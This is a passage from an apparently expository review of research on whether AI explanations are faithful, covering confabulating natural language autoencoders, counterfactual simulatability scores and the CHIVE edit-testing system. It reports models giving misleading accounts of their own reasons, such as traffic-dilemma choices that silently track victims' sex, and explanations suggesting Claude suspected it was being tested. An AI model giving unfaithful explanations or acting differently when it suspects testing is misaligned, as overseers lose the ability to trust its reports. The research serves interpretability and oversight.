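Training did remove false text that carried no information. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every initial description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The sentence could not help the reconstructor tell activations apart because it was the same for every one.

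These results come from one small model and a fifth of the training documents Anthropic used. But the released Qwen NLA, which was trained on the full set, does no better in a separate check of its claims.

### Separate judges for usefulness, support and writing

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, made that check as part of a wider evaluation. They used one language model for three separate judging tasks and restricted what it could see in each:

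- To measure usefulness, it reads only the explanation and answers questions about the source text or about what the model did next.
- To measure support, it reads the explanation and the source, splits the explanation into assertions, and labels each as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- To measure writing quality, it reads only the explanation and counts defects such as unclear wording, inconsistency and repetition.

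In one source, Jonn Hart is a stage name and his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen NLA's explanation calls him Kristopher Ellis, then gives his last name as Scott Gellell, and then calls him Tracy Ellzell. The invented names fail the support check, and the inconsistency counts as a writing defect. A reader would still learn that the text is about somebody's real name, which is enough to answer many questions about the text.

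The four released NLAs follow the same pattern:

| NLA for | Accuracy on classification questions | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The classification questions cover things like topic, sentiment, language and tense, and most don't require accurate details. In the support check, an assertion fails unless the source states or implies it, even if nothing in the source contradicts it. All the judgements are automatic.

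Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models with Anthropic's method. The share of unsupported assertions and the number of writing defects increased as the FVE rose. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in its Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count these errors.

### Alice, Bob and the hard negative

A judge may answer well just because the explanation reveals the topic. Lek and colleagues therefore compare explanations of two similar texts that give different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same words and the same topic, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different. For the first text, the explanation of the second is a hard negative, a wrong explanation that is difficult to tell from the right one. The score is

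ln [P(correct answer | right explanation) / P(correct answer | hard negative)]

If both explanations say only that someone lent a book, the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.5 after reading either one, and the score is ln 1 = 0. If each explanation correctly names the lender, the judge might give "Alice" a probability of 0.9 after reading the right explanation and 0.1 after reading the hard negative. The score is then ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

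Average scores rose from 0.6–1.1 at the start of reinforcement learning to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps, so the explanations were conveying more than the topic. Most of the score came from the hard negative lowering the probability of the correct answer. For a judge that starts at 0.5, the right explanation could contribute at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. It contributed only 0.31 to 0.49, which is equivalent to raising the probability from 0.5 to between about 0.68 and 0.82.

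Denamganaï ran a harder test on the released Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B NLAs. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two of its claims. Scores are scaled so that a judge reading an unrelated explanation gets 0% and a perfect ranking gets 100%. Judges that read Qwen's explanations scored 58% to 74% at matching an account to the right conversation. A language model scored only 12% at ranking the true account above the false versions when it read Qwen's explanations and about 25% when it read Gemma's, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

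### Why a useful falsehood earns a reward

Suppose an activation comes from the end of "My sister drives me to work now", and three possible explanations lead to these errors (the numbers are invented):

| Explanation | True of the text? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about travel. | Yes | 0.40 |
| A brother drives the speaker to work. | No | 0.25 |
| A sister drives the speaker to work. | Yes | 0.22 |

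The false explanation earns a higher reward than the vague true one because "brother" lets the reconstructor infer that the driver is a close relative. "Sister" would earn slightly more, but the verbalizer can produce it reliably only if the activation distinguishes the two. If it doesn't, guessing still earns more than leaving the relative out.

Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness, which is that the usual reward can ignore useful information. Both the activation and the reconstruction have length 1, so the smallest average error possible after reading an explanation is

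2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that the explanation could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2, exactly as it would be with no explanation.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the explanation. In their example, the activation points right, at (1, 0), and noise moves it to (0.55, 0.50). Without an explanation, there is about a 51% chance that the original pointed right and a 44% chance that it pointed up, so the best guess is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, which moves the best guess to (0.91, 0) and cuts the error to 0.008, so the verbalizer now earns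 a reward for saying it.

| Model | Reward | Classification accuracy | Assertions unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Usual | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Usual | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
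| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported assertions with about the same classification accuracy, though most of its assertions were still unsupported. The example with four directions shows why the new reward credits more kinds of information, but not why it should reduce confabulation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward could still favor unsupported wording. They also switched to scoring explanations with a running average of the reconstructor during training, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement.

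### Rewarding true claims directly

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 check explanations from an NLA for Qwen3-8B against the preceding text and some likely continuations, and added its verdict to the reward. Doing this throughout training left the explanations with fewer false claims but made them vague. For an announcement of a Korean language event at Cornell, the normal NLA's explanation wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the explanation from the NLA trained with the added reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

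Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with only a small increase in vagueness. But the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the model's activations. The reward also doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge can't check them.

### Claims that the source text cannot settle

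An explanation is meant to describe an activation, so a claim that is false of the text may still be true of the model. When Opus 4.6 read the first line of the carrot couplet, the explanation quoted lines about a rabbit that were not in the prompt. A judge could count those quotations as confabulations, although they reflected the rhyme the model was about to write. Lek and colleagues exclude predictions about future text and claims about hidden computation from their support check, but a judge can exclude such claims only if the explanation's wording makes them recognizable.

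Explanations can also reveal information the text does not state. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text.

This is unlikely to excuse most confabulations. Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read facts directly from Qwen's activations, and they recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist. The details were apparently missing or very faint, so the verbalizer probably made many of them up. Even when the text supports a claim, the claim may not have come from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, earlier methods' descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing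 to what a model could learn from the input text.

The claims that matter most for safety are often the hardest to check. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on its website. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations changed when they made prompts more realistic, or strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested. The explanations generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, so the results do not establish that the model believed it was being tested.

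Denamganaï tested NLAs on a claim about internal processing that can be checked, namely that a model chose its answer because of a hint. Two models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and running them again without it showed whether the hint had changed their answers. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in both models' activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of that information. Bazzani and Mossing also cite evidence that NLAs do not help anyone predict how changing a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

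## Explanations tested by predicting the model's behaviour

A good explanation of a model's answer should let a reader predict whether the answer will change when the question does. Anyone who can run the model can test this, even though nobody can look up the true cause of the answer. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether the speaker in the bus passage is content with the journey to work, and explains that she dislikes asking her sister for lifts. A reader would then expect a different answer about a speaker who enjoys the shared drive. If the model still answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader.

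*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets readers predict the model's answers to altered versions of the original question, or counterfactuals. In the paper's example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it does, the explanation passes the test, even though it is false.

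### Precision, generality and plausibility

Chen and colleagues had a language model write altered questions for each explanation. People then read the explanation and either predicted the model's answer to each question or said that the explanation did not settle it. The main score is

precision = correct predictions / altered questions that the explanation settles

If a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to eight of ten questions, and the model answers six of those eight as predicted, the explanation's precision is 6/8 = 0.75. A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the eight questions. "Humans do not eat meat" has a higher generality than "Muslims do not eat pork" because a reader can apply it to more varied questions. Without this score, a model could do well by giving very narrow explanations.

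Annotators do not always agree on what an explanation implies about a model's other answers. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some annotators thought it showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others objected that it did not mention turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer, and to use common sense only for what the explanation left out. Agreement (kappa) between Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification exam was still only 0.50 for factual questions, and 0.27 when the model's task was to choose the better of two replies. The test still relies on human judgement, but researchers can compare each prediction with what the model does.

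The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. Precision was similar whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer. To check that the score could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model write explanations for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Chen and colleagues also found that precision did not correlate with plausibility, meaning how people rated an explanation's factual correctness and logic. For example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. The reasoning is coherent and the background facts are right, so a rater who saw only this answer would have had no reason to mark it down. But when the researchers asked whether it would be hard to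 find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no. Training a model to win people's approval may therefore do little to make its explanations more predictive.

### How much an explanation adds

A precision of 80% may owe little to the explanation, because a reader who knows the model's first answer and something about Morocco might predict the next answer without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the same predictor guess twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

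gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the explanation adds 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 would give the same gain. The gain is negative if the explanation makes predictions worse.

The team tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions with two possible answers about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employee turnover and traffic dilemmas. In the heart disease task, for instance, a model read a short description of a patient, decided whether the patient had the disease and explained why. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a second patient who differed in one or two details. Except in the traffic dilemmas, the second case came from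 the same dataset as the first, so the combinations of details were realistic. The team used 1,000 pairs of questions for each subject, or 7,000 in all.

Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. These are five of the 18:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
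| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models did not reliably give better ones. Gains also varied by subject, from 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a predictor would have done better without its explanations.

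A gain of 100% is usually impossible because a model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers asked two of the models each question repeatedly and estimated from their answers that a perfect predictor would have a gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains for both models were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

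### The car that swerved

In one traffic dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into an occupied crossing. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices, although it had appealed to a principle of not actively harming people. Neither explanation gave the victims' sex as a reason.

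Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is somewhat too strong, because all five might also have been wrong without the explanation. Each model also answered each question only once, so a switch in its answer might be chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because sex should make no difference. That may have been an accurate explanation, but crediting it would require asking the model the same question many times.

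### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help a predictor just by discussing the subject sensibly, even if it doesn't describe the model's reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the gain in prediction was larger with the model's own explanation, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

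In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized that her salary was low for her age and education. The researchers then asked about an employee with more education who had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, while Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

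On average, explanations borrowed from other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain in predicting a model's behaviour that its own explanations provided. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 31.7% with borrowed explanations and 35.9% with its own. Some of this may be because different models reason alike, but most of the gain cannot be evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in questions about Wikipedia passages. A predictor matched Llama 3 8B's answers to other questions 24.0 percentage points more often when it read Llama's step-by-step reasoning. The same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the information in the reasoning was therefore about the passage rather than about Llama.

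The study also compared kinds of explanation. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, but justifications that the models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4. A plain template that named the sentence with the most influence on the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points. When a language model turned the most influential evidence into a smoother sentence, the improvement was only about 2 points, so fluent wording did little to help prediction. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning did not hold in Mayne and colleagues' tests of the Qwen models, where the explanations written for users were more useful than the much longer reasoning that preceded them.

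In a LessWrong forum post summarising their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the small advantage of a model's own explanation. The model may be able to observe its own reasoning, or it may have learned facts about its own habits during training.

### What people gain from reading explanations

The predictors in these studies were language models, but explanations are mostly for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports an experiment with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question, an answer from GPT-4 (described as a "robot") and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

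The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. A second look at a question could raise confidence by itself, so the explanations may not account for all of the increase. Still, a researcher who had asked the volunteers whether the explanations helped would probably have got a misleading answer.

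The volunteers' comments show how explanations helped or misled them. One explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about who is guaranteed a lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe explanations like the second as persuasive but not diagnostic.

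Two language models did the same task on a larger set of questions and seemed to benefit far more than the volunteers did. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. But on the questions the volunteers had answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. An explanation that helps a language model predict another model may therefore be of little use to a person.

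### CHIVE: investigating odd answers from real conversations

Questions about patients and traffic dilemmas are tidy, with a fixed list of details that might matter. In ordinary use, a model may do something odd in the middle of a long conversation, and nobody knows where to start looking for the cause. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that finds such cases and runs experiments on them:

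1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single answer.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
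4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first parameter and then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said the range was 2 to 9, as if max were the upper limit. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

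The other edits help to narrow down the explanation:

| Version of the code | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Parameters named max and min | 87% |
| Named upper and lower | 57% |
| Named range and offset | 20% |
| Named multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Named a and b | 3% |
| Max and min, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Max and min, with a comment saying what each one does | 73% |

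Names that suggest limits, rather than the rest of the script, cause most of the errors. Someone who had read only Gemma's answers might have thought that the rest of the script caused the errors, or that Gemma could not do the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they score predictors only against the measured results of the edits, which do not depend on whether the explanation is right. From each investigation, they take up to two edits that changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and up to two that changed it by at most 15. The predictor estimates the probability that an edit changes the rate by at least 30 points. The ineffective edits are hard to recognise because the agent thought them promising enough to try.

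### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these edits to test three ways of reading a model's activations: activation oracles (which answer questions), NLAs (which write descriptions) and SAEs (which list active features). Each predictor read the conversation and the proposed edit, and could consult one tool up to five times. A control predictor had no tool. The table gives the probability that a predictor rated a random effective edit as more likely to matter than a random ineffective one, which would be 0.5 for guessing:

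| Available information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With an NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With an SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result held for a second model under study, for different numbers of consultations, and after an AI agent had spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs, so they had reason to want the tools to succeed.

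The tools changed the predictors' estimates, but made them worse about as often as better. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its instructions, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc because he was famous. It then lowered its probability that the edit would change the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32.

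The NLA's text usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever connected them. A language model found an explicit statement of the cause in the NLA output for only three (0.6%) of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Looser hints appeared for 47% of effective edits and 30% of ineffective ones, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

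The same kinds of tools had helped researchers find secret words and hidden motives in specially trained models. In those models, the tools revealed something that was not in the text, so an unexpected word was a strong clue. But when a model behaves oddly in an ordinary conversation, the cause is often already visible in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know which of the many visible details mattered.

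### Models explaining their own odd answers

The models' own explanations did no better on this material. Five predictors of different strengths gained nothing from the explanations of Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Mayne and colleagues did find gains, but CHIVE deliberately selects unexpected behaviour in open-ended conversations, where a conventional reason is more likely to be wrong. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first, with the reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

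Karvonen and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on CHIVE's explanations. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

Training the models to predict the effects of edits was more successful. They improved on new conversations and on a different kind of test, in which the prompt contains a planted hint such as a professor's supposed opinion. The improvement does not seem to come from self-observation, because when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same results about one of the two, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well.

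A model can also be trained to write reasoning that makes its answers predictable. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) includes an instruction telling a model that a simulator will read its reasoning and predict its answer to a changed question. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a method in that study improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

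### The choice of edits

The result of a prediction test depends on which edits the researcher chooses. If 95 of 100 edits are too trivial to change the model's answer, a predictor who always says "no change" will be right 95% of the time, and even a perfect explanation can add only five percentage points. If the researcher instead selects edits so that about half of them change the answer, the same explanation may appear far more useful.

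In Mayne and colleagues' tests of Qwen 3 32B, the gain from explanations fell steadily as the maximum number of details that could differ between the two cases rose from one to three to five. In the January study, replacing a key word with a related one gave the weaker language model its largest improvement in four of six comparisons. For the stronger model, changing words such as "some" and "all" was among the most effective edits. Adding background facts did much less for that model, which already predicted those answers fairly well.

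Large edits also require readers to predict answers that depend on information outside the explanation. In an example from the earlier work by Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea gives their weights as 2 grams and 1 gram. It does not include the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, so a reader cannot use it to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore use cases that differ in only one or two details. They argue that realistic changes to two details at once show whether an explanation captures how the details combine.

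The drawback is that a surprising answer can be hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white manager who had never married earned more than $50,000, and cited her job. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced manager who was otherwise identical. The explanation was misleading, but this pair of questions is not enough to determine whether race, marital status or both changed the prediction.

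CHIVE favours edits that change one thing and discards results that another agent cannot reproduce. This makes the causes clearer but leaves out messier behaviour. To check whether this selection caused the negative result for the tools, CHIVE repeats the test on all 4,433 unfiltered edits for Gemma and again finds no benefit. Hong and Roth conclude more generally that the edits are part of the measurement, so choosing them is not neutral.

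### The skill of the predictor

The same explanation can also score differently with different predictors. If a weak predictor improves from 0.60 to 0.76, the normalised gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement, is 0.40. A strong predictor that scores 0.90 without the explanation might reach only 0.91, a gain of 0.10. Normalising does not remove the difference, because the strong predictor may have already worked out most of what the explanation says.

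In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate both without explanations (79.4%) and with them (84.2%), but its normalised gain was only 23%. Weak predictors also expected the model's answers to change too often, and explanations reduced this error. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% with one. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from learning that the model's answers were stable, rather than from understanding the reasons for them.

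Mayne and colleagues reply that the predictors largely agreed on which models had the more useful explanations. Agreement between the rankings was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.95 when they compared averages over different sets of four predictors. This supports using the gain to compare models, but a figure such as 35% can be interpreted only if the researcher also names the predictors.

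A strong predictor may need no explanation, in which case a score of zero would not show that the explanation was false. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors did well from the conversation alone, so in a version of the test with a reasoning model, they looked separately at cases where the predictor had been unsure. The tools still did not help, although these cases left more room for improvement. But nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

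### Whether the stated cause was at work

Correct predictions do not prove that an explanation gives the real cause of a model's answers. Suppose a model's explanation attributes a heart disease diagnosis to the patient's age, when the model relied on cholesterol. If the older patients in the test also have higher cholesterol, a reader who follows the explanation will predict most of the answers correctly. The error will show only in older patients with low cholesterol or younger patients with high cholesterol.

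Editing the prompt one detail at a time gives stronger evidence, because it shows whether that detail affects the answer. Renaming max and min nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake, so the names were a cause of it. But at least two explanations of how they caused it predict this result. The names may have led Gemma to follow the pattern of similar functions whose range does end at max, or they may have made it less likely to check its arithmetic.

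The researchers mostly limit their claims to avoid this objection. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that edits can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation. Hong and Roth say an explanation can improve predictions even if the model made it up after the fact, and they do not claim the explanations in their January study are faithful.

Mayne and colleagues claim more by presenting their score as a measure of faithfulness. In their summary, they distinguish whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning from whether writing it helped produce the answer. They study only the first question because they expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This distinction answers the objection that a model may have decided before explaining itself, but it does not show that the reasons the model gave were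 the real ones. Their better evidence is the comparison with borrowed explanations, where the advantage was small.

Researchers have to intervene inside the model to find out what happened there, as in the experiment that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictors change the model's activations, because that could come close to running the edit and reading off the answer.

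This leads to a further objection, which Karvonen and colleagues raise themselves. Anyone who can run the model can try an edit and see the result, so a tool that predicts the result has no direct use. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such tools are most needed where no edit can settle the matter, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The more often a tool identifies the right cause in the easier cases that can be checked, the more trust it deserves in those that cannot. This argument holds only if the two kinds of case are alike, and they acknowledge that there may be important differences.
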